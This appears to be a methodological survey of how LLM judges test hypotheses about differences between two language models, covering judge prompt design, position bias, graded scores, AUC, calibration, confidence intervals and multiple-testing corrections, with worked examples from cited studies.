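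In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) test a different kind of claim. They take pairs of responses with recorded preferences and have an LLM propose principles that might explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". An LLM judge then votes on each pair for each principle, answering "A" or "B" for the response that the principle favours, or "None" if the principle doesn't apply. A program compares the votes with the recorded preferences and counts correct, incorrect and not relevant votes separately (corresponding to +1, -1 and 0), so a principle isn't penalised on pairs where it doesn't apply.

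A principle that rarely applies may still be dropped from the final list. By default, Findeis and colleagues discard any principle relevant to less than 10% of the data, because they want principles that generalise. The same cut-off would have removed the harmful-advice hypothesis, which had a frequency of 3.4%. The cut-off is reasonable for summarising a dataset in about five rules, but it would be a bad default for finding rare and dangerous behaviour.

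Their prompt forbids ties and tells the judge to vote on every rule "even if you are unsure". "None" therefore has one meaning, which is an improvement on Kempf and colleagues' "N/A". But the judge has to turn ties and doubtful cases into votes for A or B.

Once Findeis and colleagues have their list of principles, they give the whole list to an LLM and ask it to predict preferences on new pairs. Here the LLM has to choose at random if no principle applies, because every pair needs a prediction. The accuracy score therefore doesn't separate abstentions from errors. If the principles apply to 60% of pairs and are right on 80% of those, and the LLM guesses on the rest, it will be right on 68% of all pairs. Principles that apply to every pair and are right 68% of the time would get the same score.

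A follow-up, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), keeps the three possible votes and defines "N/A" to include ties. But its prompt never mentions ties. It tells the judge to be decisive, to answer "None" only if a rule "truly cannot apply to either text", and to choose the better fit when uncertain. A judge that follows these instructions will seldom report a tie, so most ties presumably end up as votes for one of the texts. Kempf and colleagues' work has the same gap between definition and prompt.

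The VibeCheck judges of Dunlap and colleagues give a 0 for ties, inapplicable axes and answers that change with the order of the responses, so readers can't tell these cases apart from the scores. VibeCheck also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, for each axis on held-out items. This helps because an axis with many doubtful zeros would probably have a low kappa.

| Judge | Hypothesis doesn't apply | Responses are equal | Judge is unsure |
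|---|---|---|---|
| Kempf and colleagues | "N/A" | "N/A", but only after four tie-breakers | Tie-breakers first; the prompt is inconsistent about "N/A" |
| Jiang and colleagues | NO | The same answer for both | NO |
| Findeis and colleagues | "None" | Must pick one | Must pick one |
| Clifford and colleagues | "None" | No instruction | Picks the better fit |
| Dunlap and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 if the answer changes with order |

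### Asking first whether the hypothesis applies

All of these judges answer one question per hypothesis, so whether it applies and which response wins get settled together. An alternative is to ask two questions. A prompt for this could read:

> You will see a user's prompt, two responses and a list of hypotheses, each with a trigger and a behaviour. Treat each hypothesis separately.
>
> **Question 1.** Does this item meet the trigger? Answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". Ignore whether either response shows the behaviour.
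>
> **Question 2.** Answer this only if your first answer was "yes". Which response shows the behaviour more? Answer "1" or "2" if there is a definite difference, even a small one. Answer "equal" if both show it to the same extent, "neither" if neither shows it, and "unclear" if you cannot decide from the texts. A response does not show the behaviour just because the other response does the opposite.
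>
> Return one JSON object with both answers for every hypothesis.

A "no" to Question 1 becomes 0. "Neither" also becomes 0, but the program records that the trigger was met. "Equal" becomes a tie, and "unclear" in answer to either question gets its own label. The last sentence of Question 2 covers the bare Python code that won a point for formality.

When the trigger lies entirely in the user's prompt, the two questions can go in separate calls, and the first call can omit the responses. The judge then can't mark a hypothesis as applicable because the responses differ, or as inapplicable because they are hard to compare. The answers to the first question also don't depend on the models being compared, so a researcher can reuse them for every later pair tested on the same prompts.

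This design has its own problems. Someone has to write a trigger for every hypothesis, and hypotheses meant to hold for every response should skip the first question. If the trigger is partly in the response, as with a hypothesis about how a model indents code, the judge has to see the responses when it answers the first question. Its figures will also not be comparable with published figures from a one-question judge.

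A less obvious drawback of asking two questions is that errors compound. If the judge recognises 90% of the items to which a hypothesis applies, and picks the right response on 90% of those, only 81% of the applicable items get the correct verdict. On an item where the hypothesis doesn't apply, the judge has two chances to reach the correct verdict of 0, since it can still answer "neither" after a mistaken "yes". So a two-question judge will probably abstain too often, unlike Kempf and colleagues' prompt, which leads the judge to commit too often.

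Clifford and colleagues had six LLMs apply the same principles to the same pairs of responses. On average, two models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both thought it applied, they agreed on the direction 72.2% of the time. But most principles rarely apply, so models can often agree by chance on whether one does. The principles selected for the constitutions applied to about 17% of test pairs on average, and two judges who each marked a random 17% of pairs as applicable would agree 72% of the time. For direction, random agreement is 50%. Relative to chance, the models did worse on whether a principle applied. This comparison is rough because the two samples of principles aren't quite the same, but it's a good reason to test judgements of whether a principle applies as carefully as judgements of direction.

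### One random order or both

Randomising the order of the responses stops position bias from consistently favouring one model, but any single verdict can still depend on which response came first. The alternative is to judge every item twice, once in each order.

Suppose a hypothesis that favours Model A applies to 100 items. On 80 of them, the judge's verdict depends on the content of the responses, and 72 of those verdicts are +1. On the other 20, the judge picks whichever response comes first.

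| Procedure | +1 | -1 | Changes with order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A always first | 92 | 8 | – | 92% |
| Model A always second | 72 | 28 | – | 72% |
| One random order (on average) | 82 | 18 | – | 82% |
| Both orders | 72 | 8 | 20 | 90% |

A fixed order can make the hypothesis look better or worse than it is. A random order gives a figure in between, but that figure still includes the 20 arbitrary verdicts, which only the last procedure identifies.

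The program should store both raw answers after undoing the swap, and then combine them:

- If both answers pick the same model's response, record the directional verdict.
- If both are "N/A", record 0.
- If the two answers pick different models' responses, label the item "order-dependent".
- If one picks a response and the other is "N/A", label it order-dependent too, but keep a separate count, because the judge may have changed its mind about whether the hypothesis applies.

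Recording a change as 0, as Dunlap and colleagues do, gives the same frequency and accuracy. But it implies that the hypothesis didn't apply to those items, when in the example above it applied to all 20. Order-dependent items reflect the judge's uncertainty, so they belong with "unclear". It is usually worth reading ten or so of them, since near-ties and badly worded hypotheses need different fixes.

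Some verdicts would have changed even without a swap. Clifford and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 in all their calls, but in repeated runs the same model agreed with itself on direction only 80.5% of the time. Telling the judge that it is "deterministic", as Kempf and colleagues' prompt does, is unlikely to fix this. To measure the effect of order, a researcher can run a small sample twice in the same order and subtract the share of verdicts that change from the share that change after a swap. Repeated calls should also contain the same hypotheses in the same sequence, or it won't be clear what caused the change.

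A program can also swap the labels on votes it already has, without asking the judge again. Clifford and colleagues describe swapping A and B and flipping the votes to reduce position effects. This balances a dataset, which is useful if another model will learn from it, but finding out whether the judge would have voted differently takes a second call with the responses swapped. A verdict that stays the same after the swap may still be wrong, because a judge that always prefers the longer response will do so in either order.

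### Counting the calls

Testing 40 hypotheses on 500 items takes 20,000 decisions. With ten hypotheses per call, each item needs four calls, for a total of 2,000 calls in one order or 4,000 in both orders. With one hypothesis per call, the totals are 20,000 and 40,000.

These numbers sound worse than they are. Clifford and colleagues paid an average of $0.68 per million input tokens and $3.27 per million output tokens across their six models (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Kempf and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so a call with two responses, ten hypotheses and the instructions comes to perhaps 3,000 tokens. At those prices, the approximate costs are:

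| Design | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hypotheses per call, one order | 2,000 | $5 |
| Ten hypotheses per call, both orders | 4,000 | $9 |
| One hypothesis per call, one order | 20,000 | $40 |
| One hypothesis per call, both orders | 40,000 | $80 |
| Two questions in separate calls, second question in both orders | 4,000 | $6 |

The last row is for the case where half of the hypotheses apply to a typical item. The first question takes 2,000 short calls that omit the responses. About 20 hypotheses per item remain, so the second question takes 1,000 calls in each order. The saving is larger if only a few hypotheses apply to most items. A written reason of about 100 tokens per decision would add roughly $7 for each order, however the decisions are grouped.

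At these prices, there is little reason to skip the second order. Batching saves more money, but an LLM's answer to one hypothesis can influence its answer to the next. Findeis and colleagues batch their principles and acknowledge this risk, though they expect it to be smaller for choices between two responses than for other kinds of label. It makes sense to keep near-duplicates and opposites, such as "more formal" and "more casual", out of the same call and to vary the grouping from item to item.

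With a judge that costs ten times as much per token, the most expensive design would cost about $800, which makes a pilot worthwhile. The pilot could run the second order on 100 of the 500 items, which takes only 400 extra calls with ten hypotheses per call. If hardly any verdicts change, one random order is probably enough for the remaining items. If many change, the hypotheses whose verdicts changed are the ones to judge in both orders.

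## Using graded scores instead of three labels

A judge can also answer with a number, such as a rating from 0 to 100 for how well a response fits a hypothesis. This suits behaviours that come in degrees. A comparative judge with three verdicts records that one response was more formal but not by how much. A scale can pick up a small, consistent difference between two models even if few of their responses would count as clearly formal.

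The drawback of a graded score is that one number has to cover several situations that labels keep apart. Pope and colleagues compare a model before and after an intervention, and their work shows both what a scale can do and what it obscures.

### Scoring responses without knowing the source

Pope and colleagues first group related prompts into contexts. For each context, an LLM writes a hypothesis that describes both models, for example, that the original model largely presents people as entertainers, while the modified model recasts them as political figures.

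The judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, then reads the hypothesis and one held-out prompt with its response, but is not told which model wrote the response. It answers with a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means the response definitely comes from the original model and 0 means it definitely comes from the modified one. Half of the responses come from each model.

If the hypothesis is any good, the original model's responses should tend to score higher. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how strong this tendency is. It is the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random response from the modified model, with ties counting half:

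$$\text{AUC} = P(s_1 > s_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_2)$$

Here s₁ is the score of the original model's response and s₂ the score of the modified model's. Suppose three responses from the original model score 80, 60 and 50, and three from the modified model score 60, 40 and 30. Of the nine pairs, the original model wins seven, ties one and loses one, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means no separation, and below 0.5 means the hypothesis has the two models reversed. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that scores every response ten points higher gets the same AUC.

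A Mann–Whitney test then gives the probability (the p-value) of an AUC at least this high if both models' scores came from the same distribution. With 135 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.05, about seven would pass by luck even if none were right. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of M with a threshold of 0.05 × i/M. It accepts every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. On average, this keeps false discoveries to about 5% of the accepted hypotheses.

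The number of scores limits which differences the test can detect. If there are no ties, the smallest AUC that passes with N scores is roughly

$$0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where z depends on the threshold and is about 3.37 for the strictest of the 135 thresholds. That gives 0.72 for 80 scores, 0.64 for 200 and 0.60 for 400. Once some hypotheses have passed, the others face looser thresholds, so somewhat lower AUCs can pass too. Generating and testing a hypothesis cost about $0.09 on average.

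### Planted personas and real interventions

Pope and colleagues tested the method on differences they had planted. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone interested in acquiring wealth. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, and looked for each persona using prompts about the other 35.

On average, 34.6 of the 35 contexts produced a hypothesis that passed the test. The mean AUC was 0.94 on held-out prompts from the same context and 0.88 on prompts from other contexts. According to a separate LLM judge, every run produced at least one hypothesis that named the planted persona, and an average of 65% of contexts produced one. That percentage ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

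The hypotheses that didn't name the persona still had an average AUC of 0.90 within their context. A high AUC therefore means that a description helps the judge tell the models apart, but not that it is the best description of the difference. The models in this experiment were probably easy to tell apart. In one printed example, the unmodified model says that as an AI it has no personal opinions, while the other speaks as a Hindu. Any hypothesis that mentions the AI disclaimer would separate those two.

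The case studies used real interventions and three sets of prompts: Persona (statements about 135 traits and opinions), BOLD (sentence openings from Wikipedia) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The figures are averages over three runs. The AUCs cover only hypotheses that passed, so they overstate how well a typical hypothesis does.

| Intervention | Prompts | Passed | AUC, same context | AUC, other contexts |
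|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 25 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 13 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Editing ten facts | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 37 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | TruthfulQA | 13 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
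| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

On a standard test using the Persona statements, editing the model changed its probability of answering "Yes" by only about 0.015 on average. But in free text the edited model often drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and one of the ten edits had inserted the Albanian capital, Tirana, as an answer. A judge that reads whole responses can notice that two models respond very differently to a statement even when they agree with it equally often.

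Researchers expected unlearning Harry Potter to have little or no effect on prompts about personality and values, and none of the 135 hypotheses on those prompts passed. Their average AUC was 0.50. This is reassuring, but the two models do differ, so the right answer may not have been zero. Comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner test. On TruthfulQA the average was 0.47, partly because some hypotheses were ambiguous about direction or had it reversed. The Mann–Whitney test was one-sided, so it rejected those. The method found a mild side effect on BOLD, where the modified model more often left blanks or gave vague and incorrect completions.

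### Three meanings of a score of 50

The hypothesis about entertainers and political figures had an AUC of 0.877 in its own context and 0.555 in others. The lower figure could mean that the hypothesis is often wrong in other contexts or that most prompts there aren't about people, and the AUC doesn't distinguish between the two.

The trouble starts with the individual scores. A judge could reasonably give 50 to each of these three invented responses:

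- A list of Saturn's moons, because the hypothesis doesn't apply.
- A biography of a film star who became an exiled dissident, because both descriptions fit equally well.
- The sentence "She was well known in the capital", because the judge can't tell which description fits.

Two simple cases show what this does to the AUC. Both assume that the judge uses only three scores: 100 if the response fits the original model's description, 0 if it fits the modified model's, and 50 if the hypothesis doesn't apply. They also assume that each model's responses score 100 as often as the other's score 0, and that we draw the two responses independently.

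In the first case, the hypothesis applies to 10% of each model's responses and is always right. The original model's response scores 100 with probability 0.1 and then always beats the other model's response. Otherwise it scores 50 and wins only if the other response scores 0. It therefore wins with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In the second case, the hypothesis always applies but is right only 55% of the time.

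| Hypothesis | Original scores higher | Tie | Original scores lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to 10%, always right | 19% | 81% | 0% | 0.595 |
| Always applies, right 55% of the time | 30.25% | 49.5% | 20.25% | 0.55 |

Both hypotheses look weak. But the first is completely reliable about something rare, while the second is barely better than a coin toss. Under the same assumptions, a hypothesis that applies to a share f of responses and is right on a share a of those has

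$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + f(2a-1)\left(1 - \frac{f}{2}\right)$$

When f is 1, the AUC equals a, so a hypothesis that always applies and is right 59.5% of the time also gets an AUC of 0.595. Kempf and colleagues make the same complaint about another single figure, the difference in how often a behaviour occurs in two models, so they report frequency and accuracy separately.

The p-value can help distinguish these two cases, but only if the judge gives all irrelevant items the same score. With 200 scores, the average result gives a p-value of about 0.000004 in the first case and about 0.08 in the second. The first is so small because nearly all the scores are tied at 50 and every exception points the same way. If the judge instead scatters the irrelevant items at random between 40 and 60, the AUC is still 0.595 on average, but the p-value rises to about 0.01, which is too large to pass the strictest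 of the 135 thresholds (about 0.0004). A prompt for a single scale should therefore specify one exact score for "does not apply".

### Two scales for presence and direction

A more thorough fix is to ask for two numbers. The first is presence, meaning how much in the response the hypothesis can be tested on. The second is direction, meaning which of the two descriptions fits better. With presence from 0 to 4 and direction from -2 (modified model) to +2 (original model), the examples become:

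| Response | Single scale | Presence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of Saturn's moons | 50 | 0 | Leave blank |
| A film star who became an exiled dissident | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| "She was well known in the capital" | 50 | 1 | Unclear |
| An actor's film roles and nothing else | 100 | 4 | +2 |

The direction has to stay blank when presence is 0, because entering a 0 would bring back the original problem. The judge still needs the "unclear" label, because a direction of 0 means both descriptions fit equally well.

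Researchers can now report the share of responses with a presence of at least 1, and compute the AUC for direction on those responses alone. They should also compare presence between the models. If one model writes about people's careers twice as often as the other, that is a finding, and the AUC would not reflect it.

It's better to ask for the two scores in separate calls. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLMs that grade essays, reports that scores produced in the same call are influenced by a common impression of the essay. For example, a judge that gives an essay's argument a high score may also score its grammar too highly. Scoring each dimension in its own call halved this effect in one test. A judge of behaviour could similarly rate presence too high whenever the direction is obvious.

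In a simpler version for comparative judging, the judge scores each response separately for how strongly it shows one behaviour. The higher score is the presence and the difference between the scores is the direction, so scores of 3 and 1 give a presence of 3 and a direction of +2. If the hypothesis has a trigger, the judge also has to check the trigger.

### Whether the numbers mean what they seem to

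A rule such as "count scores above 70 as +1" depends on the scores' values as well as their order, so calibration matters. If we read a score as a probability, the judge is calibrated when about 80% of the texts it scores at 80 come from the original model. For ratings of quality, researchers usually call a judge calibrated if its scores match those that people give.

Recent evidence suggests that LLM judges rank responses more reliably than they assign absolute scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 numerical ranges, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. After they rescaled all the scores to 0–100, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the same response's score on the 0–5 range. The judge seemed to give familiar numbers more often. Its most common score was 5 on the 0–5 range, which rescales to 100,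 but 7.0 on a range from 6.2 to 7.2, which rescales to 80.

Kim and colleagues also measured how well 17 judges separated correct from incorrect answers to difficult science and maths questions. Gemma-3-4B had a respectable AUC of 0.875, but changing the scoring range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 shifted 88% of its scores by more than 10 points. GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.934, and only 12.7% of its scores shifted that much. Someone using Gemma only to rank answers would hardly have noticed a problem, but a fixed cut-off would have given very different results on the two ranges.

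Essay grading shows the same pattern. According to *LLM Judges as Raters*, two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. LLM judges also tend to give inflated scores that cluster near the top of the scale and often tie, according to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which tested 12 judges, including three trained specifically for judging.

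*PRECISE* (2026) reports one exception. Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether documents were relevant to a search query, and it scored nearly all relevant documents at 0.5 or more and most irrelevant ones at 0.4 or less. An older model may have done well here because relevance to a query is fairly clear-cut.

These studies all concern quality, correctness or relevance. The closest evidence for hypotheses about behaviour comes from Pope and colleagues, who repeated their case studies with two other judges. Different judges' scores on the same texts correlated at only 0.37 to 0.63. For the model with edited facts, an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts passed with Qwen as the judge, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The three judges agreed on which interventions had the largest effects, but agreed much less on which individual hypotheses should pass.

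They also compared Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Qwen was better calibrated than Gemini in all nine combinations of intervention and prompts, but better than GPT-5-nano in only four. Qwen's AUCs were usually higher than GPT-5-nano's, so the judge that separates the models best isn't always the one whose scores work best as probabilities.

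### Coarse or fine

There is little evidence that a scale from 0 to 100 works better than one from 0 to 5. Pope and colleagues also tried a 0–10 scale and found that it made only a marginal difference to their AUCs.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 people and six LLMs to score the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the two groups, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 means identical scores), was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. However, raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compares the scales' ranges rather than how many steps they have. The ranking also depended on the task, as 0–10 did best on open-ended chat questions and 0–100 on rating how similar two sentences are.

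*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found even less of a pattern. It tested five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and small judge model, and each range was best at least once.

No option is clearly best, so a short scale with a written description of each level is a sensible default, because people can also use it to label items. Kempf and colleagues use a similar scale to have LLMs rate how interesting a hypothesis is from 1 to 5. Their prompt gives example hypotheses for scores of 1, 3 and 5, and they average the ratings of three LLMs. They still consider the relative rankings more informative than the absolute scores.

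The description of the top score needs particular care. When Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent response, the share of maths scores that differed by more than 10 points between the 6.2–7.2 and 0–5 ranges fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended chat prompts, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because "excellent" is harder to define there.

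### Fixing cut-offs before the test

To turn scores into three verdicts, a researcher needs two cut-offs. Scores above the upper one become +1, scores below the lower one become -1, and those in between become 0. Suppose we rescale the scores so that 100 means the hypothesis is clearly right about a response and 0 that it is clearly wrong, and the judge scores 100 responses as follows:

| Score | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
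|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 | 8 | 10 |

The cut-offs then largely determine the result:

| Cut-offs | +1 | 0 | -1 | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 | 43 | 30 | 27 | 70% | 61% |
| 35 and 65 | 18 | 77 | 5 | 23% | 78% |
| 25 and 75 | 10 | 89 | 1 | 11% | 91% |

Someone who chose the cut-offs after seeing these results could present the hypothesis as common or as highly accurate. The researcher should therefore take items that people have already labelled +1, 0 or -1 from the data that produced the hypothesis, pick the pair of cut-offs that best reproduces those labels, and write it down before scoring the held-out items. Putting cut-offs between the scores the judge gives most often also helps. If 25 responses score exactly 60, changing the rule from "above 60" to "60 and above" changes the label of all 25.

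*LLM Judges as Raters* reports that calibrating on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. For a rare hypothesis, the items will have to be chosen more deliberately. If the hypothesis applies to 3.4% of responses, a random sample of 100 will contain only about three or four useful ones.

A cut-off applies only to the judge, version and prompt it was set for. In the essay audit, an upgrade within the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. Rescoring the same small set of labelled items after every change is an easy precaution.

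Other methods adjust the whole scale. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses only the order of a judge's scores and matches percentiles, so the judge's 80th percentile becomes the 80th percentile of human scores. This is useful when the score itself is the result. A researcher who only needs three verdicts can use two well-chosen cut-offs instead.

### Graded verdicts from labels

It is also possible to keep the three labels and still get a graded result. Before an LLM writes a label, it assigns a probability to each option, and some interfaces make these probabilities available. Once a program has converted the judge's options into verdicts, three items might look like this:

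| Item | +1 | 0 | -1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis doesn't apply | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0 |
| It applies, but the judge is torn | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0 |
| It applies and is probably right | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

For ordinary quality scores, researchers often average over the judge's score distribution, which usually works better than taking the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes the advantage to the fact that the most likely score is the same whether the judge is nearly certain of it or only slightly prefers it.

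With three verdicts, however, the average merges abstention with uncertainty, as the first two rows show. Keeping all three probabilities is better. The sum of the probabilities of +1 and -1 indicates whether the hypothesis applies, and their ratio indicates its direction. One call therefore gives much the same information as two scales, although ties still need their own label.

This works less well if the judge writes out its reasoning first. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when the researchers used the average. A judge that has just argued for one label will likely give that label nearly all the probability. A researcher who wants both reasons and probabilities can collect the probabilities first, then ask for reasons only on the doubtful items.

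If the interface doesn't reveal probabilities, the program can send the same question ten times and count the votes. Six votes for +1 and four for -1 suggest the judge is uncertain between the two labels, while ten votes for 0 suggest a clear abstention. The vote shares measure how consistent the judge is, not how likely it is to be right. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that repeating calls made essay scores more stable but no more accurate.

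### Choosing between labels and a scale

Labels are the better default, and the right choice whenever a hypothesis has a trigger or someone will want to know how often it applies. The harmful-advice hypothesis needs labels because its AUC would be close to 0.5 no matter how reliable it was.

A single scale works well when nearly every response can test the hypothesis, the behaviour varies by degree, and the question is whether two models differ rather than how often. "Model A writes more formally than Model B" meets all three conditions. Two scales, or labels with their probabilities, are better when the behaviour varies by degree but many responses can't test the hypothesis, as with how enthusiastic a model sounds when a user shares good news.

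## Turning verdicts into frequency and accuracy

Once the judge has worked through the held-out items, the researcher has a column of verdicts for each hypothesis. Summarising it takes three numbers: n₊, the count of +1 verdicts; n₋, the count of -1 verdicts; and n, the count of all items, including zeros, ties and unclear cases. The rates are then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-} \qquad \text{net score} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

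If there are no directional verdicts, accuracy is 0/0, and the program should leave it blank instead of printing 0%.

The net score follows from the other two. Write f for frequency and a for accuracy. The +1 verdicts make up a share f × a of all items and the -1 verdicts a share f × (1 - a), so

$$\text{net score} = fa - f(1-a) = f(2a-1)$$

Kempf and colleagues apply this identity to the same two hypotheses that looked weak by AUC. The rare one applies to 10% of items and is always right, while the common one applies to every item and is right 55% of the time. On 500 items, the rare one gets 50 verdicts of +1 and none of -1, and the common one gets 275 of +1 and 225 of -1. Both have a net score of 50/500, or 0.1.

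If the judge only records whether each response shows the behaviour, the net score is the difference between the two models' rates of that behaviour. Items where both models show it add equally to both rates, so only items where one model shows it and the other doesn't contribute to the difference. The hypothesis about tables in the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a net score of 10.6 percentage points. The text search found tables in 13.9% and 0.7% of the two versions' responses, a difference of 13.2 points. Comparing these two differences is fairer than comparing the search results with the hypothesis's frequency, and the match is still reasonable.

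### Results on three pairs of models

For both fine-tuned models, the hypotheses from each generation method had a mean accuracy above 87%, where random guessing would get 50%. For the two Gemini versions, the mean was 63.4% for the method that uses only LLMs and 72.3% for the one that uses a sparse autoencoder.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that the Gemini versions differ more subtly, or in ways that depend more on context. That seems likely, because fine-tuning cut the Qwen model's average response from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, a difference a judge could easily notice. The judge's tie-breakers may also have pulled accuracy towards 50%.

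Frequencies ranged over nearly the whole scale in all three experiments, with standard deviations of 24 to 31 percentage points, so a mean frequency is not very informative. The two methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. On the five-point scale, the LLM-only method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3, and the other method between 2.4 and 3.5.

Kempf and colleagues expect a trade-off between frequency and accuracy, because narrow behaviours are easier to verify but occur less often. Their 18 printed examples show a weak trade-off. The six rarest hypotheses average 92% accuracy, the middle six 87% and the six most common 85%. But the hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives shorter responses is both common and accurate, and a rare hypothesis isn't necessarily accurate.

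### How much 17 verdicts can establish

Accuracy is calculated only from the directional verdicts. The harmful-advice hypothesis has an accuracy of 100% because it was right in all 17 of them. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 90% would be right 17 times out of 17 about one time in six.

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true accuracies consistent with this result. Its lower end is the true accuracy L at which a result at least this good would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 17 out of 17, L¹⁷ = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.80. The table applies the same method to other hypotheses, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

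| Hypothesis | +1 | -1 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 17 | 0 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | 83 | 3 | 96.5% | 90–99% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen uses certain pronouns more and promotes aggressive growth strategies | 14 | 3 | 82.4% | 57–96% |
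| Fine-tuned Qwen gives shorter responses | 389 | 24 | 94.2% | 91–96% |
| Preview Gemini uses tables | 55 | 2 | 96.5% | 88–99.6% |
| Preview Gemini uses clear formatting, headings and sections | 306 | 131 | 70.0% | 66–74% |

The top two rows describe much the same behaviour. The broader wording has lower accuracy, but its lower bound is higher because it is based on five times as many verdicts. Sorting by accuracy alone would put the narrow wording first, although the evidence for the broad one is stronger.

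Getting a lower bound of 95% on accuracy would take 72 directional verdicts with no misses. If 3.4% of prompts produce a directional verdict, that means about 2,100 prompts. Using only prompts that invite dangerous advice would reduce the number needed, but the frequency would then apply only to prompts of that kind.

Frequency has an interval too, and it uses all 500 items. For 17 out of 500 it runs from 2.0% to 5.4%.

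The bootstrap is a popular alternative to exact intervals. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the observed verdicts, with replacement, recalculates the figure, and repeats this thousands of times. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures which personality traits, such as politeness, a model shows more than others, or which traits human raters prefer, and it resamples 10,000 times for each trait. The bootstrap works well for many figures, but not for an accuracy of 100%. There are no -1 verdicts to draw, so every new sample also has an accuracy of 100% and the interval shrinks to a single point.

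All these intervals assume that the items are independent. If each prompt has several sampled responses, the independent units are the prompts, not the responses. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 responses per model to each of 57 prompts and calculated their intervals over the 57 prompts. Treating the 11,400 responses per model as independent would have made the intervals far too narrow. All these intervals also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, but systematic mistakes by the judge shift the rates.

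### Could it be luck?

The sign test asks how often a hypothesis with no predictive value would do this well. If +1 and -1 are equally likely, the probability of at least n₊ correct verdicts out of m directional ones is

$$p = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{k=n_+}^{m}\binom{m}{k}$$

The test drops the zeros because an item that favours neither model gives no evidence about which one the hypothesis should have named. For 17 out of 17, p is 1/131,072, or about 0.000008. For 14 out of 17, it is 834/131,072, or 0.006. With four directional verdicts, the smallest possible p is 1/16, so a hypothesis that applies to four items cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if it is right on all four.

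Testing many hypotheses makes lucky results likely. If 40 worthless hypotheses each get ten directional verdicts, the chance that at least one reaches an accuracy of 90% or more is about 35%. The Bonferroni correction, which Findeis and colleagues use, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 40 hypotheses it falls from 0.05 to 0.00125. The harmful-advice hypothesis would still pass, but an accuracy of 14 out of 17 would not.

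With this threshold, a hypothesis needs at least ten directional verdicts to pass, or a frequency of at least 2% on 500 items. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that Pope and colleagues use is more lenient when many hypotheses have small p-values. The result of 14 out of 17 would pass if at least five of the other 39 had smaller p-values. Benjamini–Hochberg is often the better choice because researchers usually follow up on the hypotheses that pass and can tolerate a few false leads. Bonferroni is safer if a single false claim would be a serious problem.

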